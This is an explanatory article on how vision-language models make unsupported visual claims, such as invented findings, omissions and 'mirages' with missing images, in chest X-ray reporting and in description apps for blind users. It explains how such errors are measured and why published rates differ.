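# Ungrounded visual claims by AI assistants in radiology reporting and in tools for blind users

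## What is an ungrounded visual claim, and why does it matter who is reading?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Radiologists use such models to draft reports on X-rays and scans. Blind and low-vision people use them, through phone apps and screen readers, to learn what a camera or a screen shows. In both uses, the models sometimes produce ungrounded visual claims, which are statements that nothing in the image supports. These claims read fluently and come without warning. Most papers use the term "hallucination" instead, which research groups define in several ways.

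An AI draft report on a normal chest X-ray might name a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that lets the lung collapse. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), which tested six models on 856 chest X-rays, puts this error in its most severe grade because a doctor who believed the draft might insert an unnecessary chest drainage tube. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives a household example, in which a description app reports a family picture in an empty frame.

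Documented cases look much like those two illustrations. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, ran five models on X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. One patient, a 35-year-old man with chest discomfort, had fluid around his left lung and an enlarged heart shadow. A model called MedVersa described both correctly but added a pneumothorax he did not have. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) describes a blind woman whose app, Be My AI, reported an object behind her. She searched and found nothing, then asked a sighted person, who confirmed that nothing was there.

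### How the model produces text

A vision-language model joins two networks, an image encoder that turns the picture into numbers and a language model that writes text from those numbers. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a small one that Northwestern University's hospitals built for their own use.

The software lays the new X-ray beside an earlier one of the same patient, in a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The encoder cuts the square into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 4,096 patches, and computes numerical features from them. The language model receives these features together with a short text: the name of the procedure, the reason for the examination, the name of the radiologist who will read it, and some details of the earlier film. It then computes a probability for every token in its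 vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), writes one token, appends it to the text and computes again, until the report ends. If $I$ stands for the image features, $q$ for the accompanying text and $w_t$ for the token at position $t$, the probability of a whole report is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid I,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t \mid I,q,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Every token therefore depends on both the picture and the words that came before it, including the user's. Chen and colleagues saw this when they asked Google's Gemini two questions about the same photograph of two garments. When they asked whether the garments matched, it answered that they didn't really. When they asked whether the garments went well with each other, the answer was "a fairly standard casual combination".

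The formula also explains why a wrong answer can come with a good explanation. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked models whether an X-ray showed a given disease, with "Yes" or "No" as the first word and a brief reason after it. They then measured how each model split its probability between those two words. On 432 X-rays that did show a pneumothorax, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave "Yes" a share of 2.6%. Lingshu, a medical model built on the same base, gave it 71.5%. After writing "No", Qwen described what a pneumothorax would look like and stated that the image showed no such thing. The reason comes after the answer and fits it, whatever the X-ray shows. No step in the loop checks the finished sentence against the image, so supported and unsupported sentences sound equally confident.

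### Fabrication, misreading, omission and mirage

The invented pneumothorax and the family picture are **fabrications**, claims that something is present when it is absent. Clinical studies call them commission errors or false-positive findings.

A **misreading** is a wrong statement about something that is in the image. Chen and colleagues give an example in which "6mg" on a medicine label is read as "8mg". In radiology, the most common example is naming the wrong side of the body. *A SAM2 and VLM-Based Automatic Radiological Reporting System for Pneumothorax Detection* includes a report in which a measuring program places the collapsed lung on the left, while the model's free text a few lines away places it on the right.

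An **omission** is a failure to mention something important that the image shows. One of the Seoul patients, a 26-year-old man with chest pain, had a large pneumothorax on the right, which four models described and Lingshu left out. At home, an omission may be a description of a medicine packet that leaves out its warning label. An omission makes no claim, but it is included here because a model can avoid every fabrication by describing very little. The two can also overlap, since "the lungs are fully expanded", written about a collapsed lung, is both a missed finding and an ungrounded statement. Wang and Li score such a denial as an omission.

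The last type is the **mirage**, which *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines as a confident description of an image that the model never received. For example, someone asks about a chest X-ray but forgets to attach it, and the model gives a diagnosis. Or a photograph of a food carton fails to upload, and the model still gives an expiry date. In the paper's tests, models invented both expiry dates and car number plates. The paper distinguishes mirages from ordinary hallucinations, in which the model adds false details to a real image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains mirages as imputation, meaning that the model fills in the missing image from the wording of the question. The separate name is also useful in practice, because ordinary software can check whether a file arrived without interpreting its contents.

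An ungrounded claim can still be true. A model that names the most common disease without using the image will sometimes be right, and a reader who sees only the text cannot tell whether a correct answer came from the image.

### Why published rates do not line up

Wang and Li report that between 61.9% and 82.3% of outputs contained a hallucination, depending on the model, while Lim and colleagues report between 0.3% and 17.4%. Both studies concern chest X-rays and appeared in 2026, but the two teams counted different things, so most of the gap is weak evidence about which models are better.

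Wang and Li counted nearly everything. Of the 44,888 errors they catalogued, 50.3% were fabrications and 30.2% omissions, and the rest included wrong locations, overstated severity and faulty reasoning. Lim and colleagues reserved the word for information that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a patient's history or a comparison with an earlier film. By that rule the pneumothorax MedVersa invented was a false positive and *not* a hallucination. Lingshu's report on the same man did contain one, since it compared his X-ray with a previous film that the model had never received. (The 0.3% belongs to AIRead, a commercial model whose maker is among the authors' employers.)

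Pooling fabrications with omissions inflates the total and also hides the fact that the two counts can rank models in opposite orders. In Wang and Li's data, Gemini 3 Flash produced 6,143 fabrications and 1,061 omissions, while LLaVA-NeXT, given the same images and questions, produced 2,845 fabrications and 2,864 omissions. Gemini was more than twice as bad on fabrications but far better on omissions. Hospitals need separate counts because some may worry more about needless chest tubes, which fabrications can lead to, and others about disease missed through omissions.

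Reviews of the field also lack a shared definition of hallucination. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, found contradictory definitions. For AI-generated scans, they recommend limiting the term to plausible but false abnormalities and classing missed lesions as "illusions". *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, a review of written output, counts both false findings and omissions as hallucinations. A scoping review of language models in healthcare, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, did not pool its sources, partly because their definitions differed.

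### Sensitivity, specificity and the false-positive rate

Three standard measures keep the two kinds of error apart. The Seoul study supplies numbers small enough to work through by hand. Each patient also had a CT scan the same day, which served as the truth, and 9 of the 478 had a pneumothorax. These are the results for MedGemma, an open medical model from Google DeepMind:

| | Pneumothorax on CT | No pneumothorax on CT |
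|---|---|---|
| Report names one | 2 | 9 |
| Report names none | 7 | 460 |
| Total | 9 | 469 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the report identifies, here 2 of 9, or 22%. *Specificity* is the share of unaffected patients whose report correctly names no pneumothorax, here 460 of 469, or 98.1%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of unaffected patients whose report wrongly names one, here 9 of 469, or 1.9%. Low sensitivity means many omissions, and a high false-positive rate means many fabrications. The radiologists' own reports identified 7 of the 9 cases and included one false positive.

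Eleven of MedGemma's reports named a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and nine of those were wrong. The false-positive rate was only 1.9%, but patients without a pneumothorax vastly outnumbered those with one, so even a low rate produced more false reports than true ones. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a useless model that never mentioned a pneumothorax would have been right about 469 of the 478 patients, more than MedGemma's 462.

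Kale and Bajwa found models that behave this way. Two of the five they tested answered "no" to all 864 pneumothorax questions, although half concerned real cases. These models had perfect specificity but zero sensitivity, which shows why a low fabrication rate means little unless sensitivity is reported too. In the same study, MedGemma had the opposite problem with atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. It detected 95% of cases but also reported the condition in 68% of the patients who did not have it.

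These measures work poorly for description apps, because a false-positive rate requires a list of absent things the model could have wrongly named, and no such list exists for a photograph of a kitchen. Accessibility studies therefore tend to count errors per description. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, gave an accurate description three points, one with a single error two points, and one with two errors one point. On that scale, a wrong seat number lowers the score as much as an invented suitcase.

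### Two readers

Older AI tools for X-rays mark or classify particular abnormalities and leave the report to a radiologist, the Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong said in an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Newer generative models write the report text. The Northwestern system produces a draft within seconds of the X-ray and shows it as a template in the radiologist's usual reporting software. The radiologist checks and edits the draft, much as a senior doctor corrects a trainee's report, and then signs it. Other clinicians act on the signed text.

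A radiologist has the image on screen and years of training in reading it, but little time. Before Northwestern introduced AI drafts, its radiologists spent about 189 seconds documenting each study, and the drafts are meant to shorten that time. Checking every sentence thoroughly would use up some of the time saved. Radiologists may also fail to look at the image properly, because people tend to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it (automation bias).

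Description apps offer the same kind of model to blind people, who are in a very different position. Be My AI, released in September 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4, describes a photograph and answers follow-up questions about it. Microsoft's Seeing AI began as a tool for recognising objects and text and now offers model-written descriptions too. Picture Smart AI does similar work inside JAWS, a screen reader for computers. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model Assistance for People with Visual Impairments* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 users of Be My AI, some of whom opened it several times a day. They used it to read their mail, tell soup cans apart, find the buttons on a microwave and match clothes.

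Many of these users cannot see the image for themselves, however much time they have. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) calls this a "verification asymmetry". In *Picture Smart Challenges*, Jones (2024), writing for the company behind JAWS, warns that without sight it may be "difficult or impossible" to notice an invented detail, and that nobody should rely on the tool alone for medical information. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which blind participants used a prototype to identify cans, crisps and other common foods. Even after repeated attempts with the objects in their hands, they caught only half of the prototype's mistakes.

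The contrast has exceptions. People with low vision may see part of what the camera sees, and a blind person who knows a room well can often tell that a description of it is wrong. How easily a reader can catch an error also depends on its type. A phantom object leaves the reader with a specific claim to check. The radiologist can look again at the edge of the lung, and the woman with Be My AI could reach behind her. An omission leaves no claim to check. A radiologist who reads the whole film may still find what was missed, but a blind person holding a medicine packet has no cue to ask about a warning that the description left out.

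## Why do models describe things that are not in the image?

Each word a vision-language model writes depends on both the image and the text so far. When the text alone makes a word very likely, only strong visual evidence will lead the model to write a different one. A faint shadow on an X-ray or a half-hidden label may be too weak.

### The language prior

The **language prior** is what the model would expect to say from the text alone, before looking at the image. Let $I$ again stand for the image, and $c$ for all the text so far. The prior probability of a word $w$ is $P(w\mid c)$, whereas the model writes from $P(w\mid I,c)$. For two competing words $a$ and $b$, the two are linked by

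$$\frac{P(a\mid I,c)}{P(b\mid I,c)}=\frac{P(a\mid c)}{P(b\mid c)}\times v,$$

where $v$ is the factor by which the image shifts the odds. If $v=1$, the image makes no difference. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate $v$ by running the model with and without the image, and several methods for correcting the prior start from this comparison.

Suppose that a blind user photographs a jar of raspberry jam and asks what flavour it is. With invented numbers, the sums might look like this:

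| | "Strawberry" | "Raspberry" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone (9 to 1 for strawberry) | 90% | 10% |
| With a poor photograph (image favours raspberry 3 to 1) | 75% | 25% |
| With a clear photograph (image favours raspberry 90 to 1) | 9% | 91% |

Both photographs make the right answer more likely, but the poor one does not make it the most likely. A model that always writes the most probable word will answer "strawberry", and the user will not learn that there was a 25% chance of a different answer.

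A model can strongly favour one answer before it sees any image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested a medical language model that cannot take images. They gave it 1,852 questions about whether a chest X-ray showed an abnormality, usually a named one. Naming a disease in the question was apparently enough to get a "Yes" from the model, which gave that answer to 92.6% of the questions, although it was correct for only about 60%.

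A prior often helps a model interpret an ambiguous image, much as a patient's symptoms help a radiologist read an X-ray. It causes errors when it is strong enough to override what the image shows.

Training contributes to models' reliance on text. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text, then train it on images paired with text. At each position, the penalty is $-\log P(w_t\mid I,c)$, where $w_t$ is the correct next word, $I$ is the image and $c$ is the preceding text. The penalty shrinks whenever the model gives that word a higher probability, whether it does so using the image or the text. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models therefore learn to ignore the image wherever the text makes the right word easier to predict. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not trace what happens inside the models.

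Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* offers some support from a later stage of training, in which a model is rewarded for each correct final answer. The version trained this way with images was the most accurate in the comparison (58.8%) but the least sensitive to the image. On PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue slides, supplying the correct image lowered the accuracy of a version trained on text alone.

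### When one finding suggests another

A model predicts each finding in a report partly from the findings it has already written. *New AI method curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports* (Page, 2026) describes University at Buffalo research on a typical error that results. An enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and fluid in the lungs (pulmonary edema) often appear together because heart failure can cause both, so a model that has reported an enlarged heart may also report lung fluid when the X-ray shows none.

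Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the odds of lung fluid based on the text alone are 1 to 9 at the start of a report and 3 to 1 after the words "the heart is enlarged". The lungs on this X-ray look fairly clear, which halves the odds in either case. Without the sentence about the heart, the odds of fluid would be 1 to 18, or about 5%. With it, they are 3 to 2, or 60%, and the model reports fluid. If the model fabricated the enlarged heart, one false finding has led to another.

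Many patients have an enlarged heart or pulmonary edema but not both. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reprints a radiologist's report on a patient who had an enlarged heart but no pulmonary edema.

The Buffalo team also describes a gradual drift, in which a model relies more on its own text and less on the image as the report grows. To counter this, their method generates the report one body region at a time and compares the X-ray with a copy in which that region is masked. It produced fewer incorrect findings than leading radiology models did. This result is consistent with the team's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the method changes several things at once.

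### Comparisons with earlier scans that do not exist

Radiologists normally compare a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, so their reports contain many phrases such as "unchanged" and "new from prior exam". Developers train models on these reports, often pairing each with only one X-ray. A single X-ray can't show whether a shadow is new, so the model learns only how often radiologists use such phrases and in what sort of report. It then writes them for patients who have no earlier scan. Lingshu's comparison in the Seoul study is one example. An invented "unchanged" could harm a patient, because a doctor has less reason to investigate a shadow that has supposedly been there for years.

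In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often models write reports that imply a comparison with earlier scans they were not given. They trained one version of MedGemma on single X-rays and another on X-rays with added context, including earlier scans and the reason for the examination. They then tested both versions without any context and counted the reports containing at least one of 33 words or phrases that suggest a comparison.

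| Part of the report | Reports tested | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings (detailed observations) | 2,668 | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression (short conclusion) | 3,955 | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The drop supports the explanation, because a model trained with earlier scans can learn to make comparisons only when it has an earlier scan to compare. The absolute rates are less certain. The count probably includes some reports that make no comparison, because the word list includes "stable", "recent" and "increased", which all have other uses. It would also miss comparisons that use words outside the list.

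### Leading questions and misleading notes

A model can describe something that is not in the image because the user's question assumes it is there. For example, "What does the warning on this packet say?" assumes that the packet has a warning. Blind users are especially likely to make wrong assumptions because they cannot see the image. The best measurements of this effect come from radiology.

RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports an experiment by Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto. They gave ten models 200 exam-style radiology questions with images and 200 without, each with four possible answers. They then repeated the questions with misleading cues. On the image questions, average accuracy changed as follows:

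| Wording | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 59.5% |
| Confident, expert-sounding statement | 14.6% |
| Hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 15.1% |
| Striking but misleading fact | 19.9% |

Random choice would score 25%, so scores below that mean the cues steered the models to wrong answers and did not just confuse them. Accuracy fell less on text-only questions, where the expert-sounding statement lowered it from 84.8% to 63.7%. Showing the models an example of a misleading prompt beforehand recovered 24.9 percentage points on the image questions, but accuracy remained well below its original level.

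Hospital software routinely sends text along with an X-ray, so models can receive such hints even though few radiologists would type them on purpose. The Northwestern system, for example, includes the reason for the examination. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested what happens when this text is wrong. For each of 240 chest X-rays, a radiologist confirmed the main finding and chose a plausible but incorrect alternative. The team then prepared notes and reports that pointed to the alternative, keeping details such as location and severity the same. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had to choose one of 12 labels.

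The analysis covers only the cases that a model got right from the X-ray alone. It measures how often the extra material made the model's answer wrong, and how often that wrong answer was the one the material suggested.

| Misleading material | Right answers that became wrong | Of these, share matching the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 64.7% |
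| Reason for the examination | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Another patient's X-ray, presented as an earlier one | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow pointing to the wrong place | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The misleading text usually led the models to the finding it named, while the misleading pictures led them to a variety of answers. When given an accurate preliminary note, the models changed only 13.3% of their right answers to wrong ones.

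These rates probably overstate how well the models had understood the image at first. From the X-ray alone they chose the right label only 8.3% to 35.8% of the time, so some of their right answers were lucky guesses that any new information might have changed. The format also didn't let them report that the note and the image disagreed. In a small follow-up, GPT-5.5 changed its answer less often when the prompt addressed possible conflicts.

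### The Mirage study

Without the image, a model has only the text to work from. In March 2026 Asadi and colleagues published tests of this kind using Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories that range from brain scans to car number plates. Each question, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", asks about an image that the team never attached. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. The *mirage rate* is the share of answers that did neither.

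The rate averaged more than 60% in every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 wrote a complete report on a normal chest X-ray. Gemini 3 Pro described a stroke in the left side of a brain, transcribed a handwritten note about checking the date on the milk, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle.

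The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the team added a type of instruction that researchers commonly use in evaluations. It tells the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, which implies, much like a leading question, that there is some. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate sharply. The companies' consumer chatbots pointed out missing images more often than the same models did through the developer interfaces, but this line removed most of that advantage. Apps and hospital systems generally use the developer interfaces, so the higher rates are more relevant to them.

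In a separate test, the team told Gemini 3 Pro that it had received one image and asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: chest X-rays, brain MRI scans, heart tracings, skin moles and pathology slides. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. One possible reason is that people write and ask about abnormal images far more than normal ones, though the team did not test this.

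Asadi and colleagues distinguish a mirage from a hallucination by its "false epistemic frame", in which the model invents the image itself, not just details of a real one, and bases the rest of the conversation on it. The two are harder to tell apart in practice, because a model that ignores an image it received may write the same text as a model that received none.

#### What happened on the benchmarks

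Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. The team ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On individual benchmarks they kept 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Some of the accuracy that remains without images comes from guessing, which the ratio does not subtract. For example, MedXpertQA-MM consists of expert-level medical questions with five options each, so random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Those scores are 45.5 and 23.9 points above guessing, so by that measure it kept only about half. Some medical questions also include a written case history, which should help a model answer even without the image.

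The team then trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, wrote that such a result means "something is deeply wrong". The fault lies largely in the test. ReXVQA questions are multiple choice, and the small model had learned from their wording which option tends to be correct. Radiologists have no such list of options when they read a real patient's X-ray, so the result doesn't suggest that text could replace the image.

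Questions that a model can answer without the image are hard to remove from such tests. Researchers often look for them by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. GPT-5.1 did worse when told the image was missing than when not told, so this check misses many flawed questions. Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five answer options per question, the same models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% with the images, down from more than 60%. These scores are close to random guessing, but the filter understates the models' ability because it keeps the questions whose text points to a wrong answer.

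None of these figures measures how accurate a model is when it receives an image, so a mirage rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of descriptions of real photographs or X-rays are false. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images, and accuracy in their tests was higher with images than without. But because models can produce fluent, detailed answers without an image, such an answer is no evidence that the model used one.

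### Tests since the Mirage study

Later work found mirages in some models but not in at least one other, so they are not an unavoidable result of building a model this way. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) asked four models to interpret a chest X-ray without supplying one, and all four reported signs of disease every time. When Lotfinia and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 4 with no image, it declined every question about whether a finding was present. When they substituted a photograph of a cat, it usually replied that it could not answer "because there is no chest".

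*Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, on questions about tissue images. The model averaged 68.1% with the images and about 21 points less with the text alone, on tests where random choice would score 32.2%. It kept roughly 69% of its accuracy without the images, which is close to the Mirage figures.

*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) extended the test from missing images to blank, noisy and unrelated ones. These are harder to deal with because they are valid files and would pass a simple check for a failed upload. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found mirage rates of 45.0% to 88.2% across ten base models given blank or wrong images. It attributes these rates to a gap in ordinary training, in which models never learn how to respond to such inputs. Retraining the models to decline cut the rates to between 2.9% and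 18.1%, which supports that explanation, although the retrained models also refused some valid images. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the expected type, such as another chest X-ray.

Models that do have an image also show internal signs of mirages. *Mirage Probes* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two models while an image was present. Using activity from one part of the network, the classifiers identified mirage behaviour with up to 75% accuracy in one model and 72% in the other.

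### Hiding the disease in a real X-ray

In everyday use, the model normally receives the image but may not use the relevant part of it. Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, tested this on two collections of chest X-rays in which boxes mark the location of each abnormality. They compared a model's report on the original X-ray with its report after they had covered the area inside a box.

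If the model still reports a disease after its visible signs are gone, the team calls this a *direct shortcut*. They also left one disease in view and covered others that appeared alongside it. If the model then failed to report the visible disease, they counted a *contextual shortcut*. For example, a model that stops reporting lung fluid when someone covers the enlarged heart was relying partly on the heart. Shortcuts varied widely among the eight models and between the two collections. The models that wrote the best reports by the usual measures did not necessarily rely most on the right part of the image.

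Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test in which they blacked out the part of the X-ray where each disease would show. MedGemma 1.5 still reported the disease in 47.4% of cases overall and in 75% of pneumothorax cases. The general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 19.6% of cases. The rate was 4% for the team's own model, which was trained on recordings of radiologists reasoning aloud while tracing the areas they were examining. But a low rate means little unless the model's sensitivity is also known. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports the same kind of persistence.

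Lotfinia and colleagues tested five vision-language models by replacing each X-ray with another patient's and keeping the question the same. LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" every time, whatever the image. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about as often when the new patient had the same diagnosis as when the diagnosis was the opposite. The other three partly used the image. When the new X-ray had the opposite diagnosis, they changed 48% to 54% of the answers they had previously got right, while a perfect reader would have changed them all. When the diagnosis stayed the same, they still changed 22% to 26% of those answers, although none should have changed.

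The same team also covered the area that radiologists had marked as showing the disease. This changed only 17.5% to 33.5% of the three models' correct answers, while covering an equally large area elsewhere changed about 10% to 15%. The language prior probably does not explain all the answers that stayed correct, because a simple classifier that uses only image features and has no language model kept about 94% of its correct answers in the same test. An X-ray evidently contains other clues to a disease besides the marked area, and in some cases the team had covered only one of several affected areas. If a claim stays the same after the marked area is covered, the model did not need that area, but it may still have used the rest of the image rather than the text.

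## How often do radiology models report findings that are not there?

Published rates range from about one report in ten, for a model trained on millions of chest X-rays, to nine in ten, for a general-purpose model given normal ones. The rates differ partly because the models do and partly because researchers count differently. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks doesn't show how often a model reports findings that are not there, since models can score well on those benchmarks without the image.

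### Counting a fabrication

Researchers count fabrications by splitting a report into separate findings and comparing each with a reference, a record of what the patient really had. Suppose a draft report reads "Small left pneumothorax. Mildly enlarged heart. No pleural effusion," while the reference lists an enlarged heart and a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The pneumothorax is a fabrication, the enlarged heart is correct, and the missed effusion is an omission.

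Large studies do most of this checking with a program called a labeller, which searches each report for a fixed list of findings and marks each one as present, absent or uncertain, allowing for phrases such as "no evidence of". CheXpert, a widely used list, has 14 entries. AuntMinnie's *Large radiology practice likes generative AI report tool* describes a practice that used a list of 155 to compare AI reports with radiologists' reports on 34,680 X-ray studies. Labellers are fast but crude. *CXR-LLaVA*, a paper on a chest X-ray model of that name, notes that the CheXpert labeller checks only whether a report names a finding, and ignores where the finding is and how many there are. The labeller would therefore count a pneumothorax reported on the wrong side as correct. Radiologists can also judge location and severity, but their time is expensive and they often disagree with one another.

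Many papers skip this step and score a draft by how many words or phrases it shares with the original report. If the radiologist wrote "There is no pneumothorax", a draft that reads "There is a pneumothorax" shares three of the four words. "Both lungs are fully expanded" agrees with the radiologist but shares none. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* adds that such scores can miss important omissions and fail to detect when a model has fallen back on stock phrases.

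Newer scores compare meaning, which helps only so far. Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, scored reports that the model RadVLM had written for 3,000 X-ray studies. The conclusions averaged 0.498 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. The detailed findings averaged only 0.251 on a stricter measure, which checks the named findings and the relations between them. (The two scales differ, so the size of the gap means little.)

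The reference can also be wrong, because it is usually the report that a radiologist wrote at the time, and radiologists miss things. In the Seoul study by Lim and colleagues, CT scans revealed a pleural effusion in 202 patients. The radiologists' X-ray reports mentioned it in 87 of them, and the reports by AIRead, the commercial model, mentioned it in 138. At least 51 of AIRead's correct statements were therefore missing from the radiologists' reports, and a study that used those reports as its reference would have counted them as fabrications. The problem may be smaller elsewhere. The radiologists in Seoul wrote very short reports, with a median of five words, and a CT scan can reveal small effusions that an X-ray does not show.

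### HalluCXR

HalluCXR, which Wang and Li published in May 2026, used 856 frontal X-rays of 220 patients from one institution. According to the original reports, 153 of these X-rays showed none of the 12 abnormalities on the team's list. Six models received each X-ray three times, with a different request each time:

- describe all visible findings
- say whether one named finding is present
- give a differential diagnosis, which is a list of diseases that could explain the image

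Software compared each of the 15,408 outputs with labels that a labeller had extracted from the original report. Two team members trained in clinical informatics checked a sample of 250 by hand and largely agreed with the software.

The table gives the percentage of outputs with at least one error.

| Model | All outputs | Normal X-rays only | Description | Yes/no question | Differential diagnosis |
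|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9 | 7.6 | 79.1 | 27.6 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1 | 69.3 | 81.7 | 20.9 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1 | 54.0 | 86.9 | 29.8 | 96.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2 | 89.1 | 95.7 | 20.8 | 97.2 |
| InternVL2 | 76.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 33.9 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3 | 43.4 | 83.2 | 65.0 | 98.8 |

The overall rates mix fabrications with omissions. A normal X-ray has nothing to omit, so the errors on normal X-rays are all fabrications, and they put the models in a different order. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are level overall but far apart on normal X-rays. Qwen2-VL has the worst rate overall and the best normal-X-ray rate of the five models that write free text, because it tends to answer "no". (BiomedCLIP writes no free text. It picks findings from a list according to how well each matches the image.)

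One of the three prompts asks for a differential diagnosis, which invites speculation. A model answering it about a healthy chest will probably name a disease, and a radiologist might do the same if pressed. The paper doesn't break down the normal X-rays by prompt, but its totals are enough to calculate a minimum fabrication rate for the other two prompts. Each model gave 459 answers about normal X-rays, 153 per prompt. Even if all 153 of GPT-5.1's differential diagnoses contained a fabrication, at least 95 of its other 306 answers (31%) did too. The same calculation gives at least 84% for Gemini. The differential diagnosis prompt therefore can't explain most of Gemini's fabrications, though it may explain more than half of GPT-5.1's.

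Low error rates on yes/no questions are weak evidence that a model can tell whether a finding is present. Wang and Li recommend such questions as a simple safeguard because they lowered error rates by an average of 55 percentage points. But the right answer was "yes" 79% of the time, so a model that always said "yes" would have been wrong on only 21% of questions. LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini were wrong on 20.9% and 20.8%. When Wang and Li gave equal weight to the cases with and without the finding, LLaVA-NeXT scored 50.0%, Gemini 52.7% and GPT-5.1 74.2%. Guessing would score 50%.

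Models most often invented common findings: hazy patches in the lung (lung opacity), pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. They most often missed rarer ones, including 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. One would expect this pattern from a strong language prior.

Mistakes in the labels must account for some of the apparent fabrications. The software may misread a report, and the radiologist who wrote it may have missed something that the model described correctly. But such mistakes are unlikely to explain a rate as high as Gemini's, since radiologists would have had to overlook an abnormality on most of the X-rays they called normal.

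The paper's severity figures are less reliable. It reports that between 36.4% and 80.2% of outputs contained a clinically dangerous error. For the five models other than GPT-5.1, another AI model, a version of Gemini, made that judgement. Human annotators checked a sample and found no errors in 38 outputs, but the AI judge flagged errors in 34 of them, so the dangerous-error rates are probably too high. The separate totals of fabrications and omissions for those five models also came from the AI judge.

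### Length, stated confidence and voting

Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, while those without errors averaged 402. When one output of each kind was picked at random, the one with errors was longer 78.2% of the time. A longer report can contain more errors simply because it makes more statements. If each statement had a 3% chance of being false, a report with 5 statements would contain an error 14% of the time, and one with 30 statements would contain an error 60% of the time.

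Wang and Li suggest treating long outputs as a warning sign, and found that a cut-off of 745 characters would catch 68.7% of the outputs with errors while flagging 10.7% of the clean ones. The cut-off works largely because the test mixed different kinds of prompts. Yes/no answers are short and often right, while differential diagnoses are long and usually counted as wrong. Among the open descriptions, which most resemble a draft report, an output with an error was longer than a clean one only 64.5% of the time. The free-text models' descriptions averaged between 1,229 and 2,084 characters, so a 745-character limit would flag nearly everything a hospital asked them to draft.

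Stated confidence was also an unreliable warning of errors. Each prompt requested a confidence score from 0 to 100%. Qwen2-VL gave a score of 100% in 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained an error. On average, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 72.5 percentage points. The gap was 41.1 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.3 for Gemini, which had the smallest gap of the five models measured.

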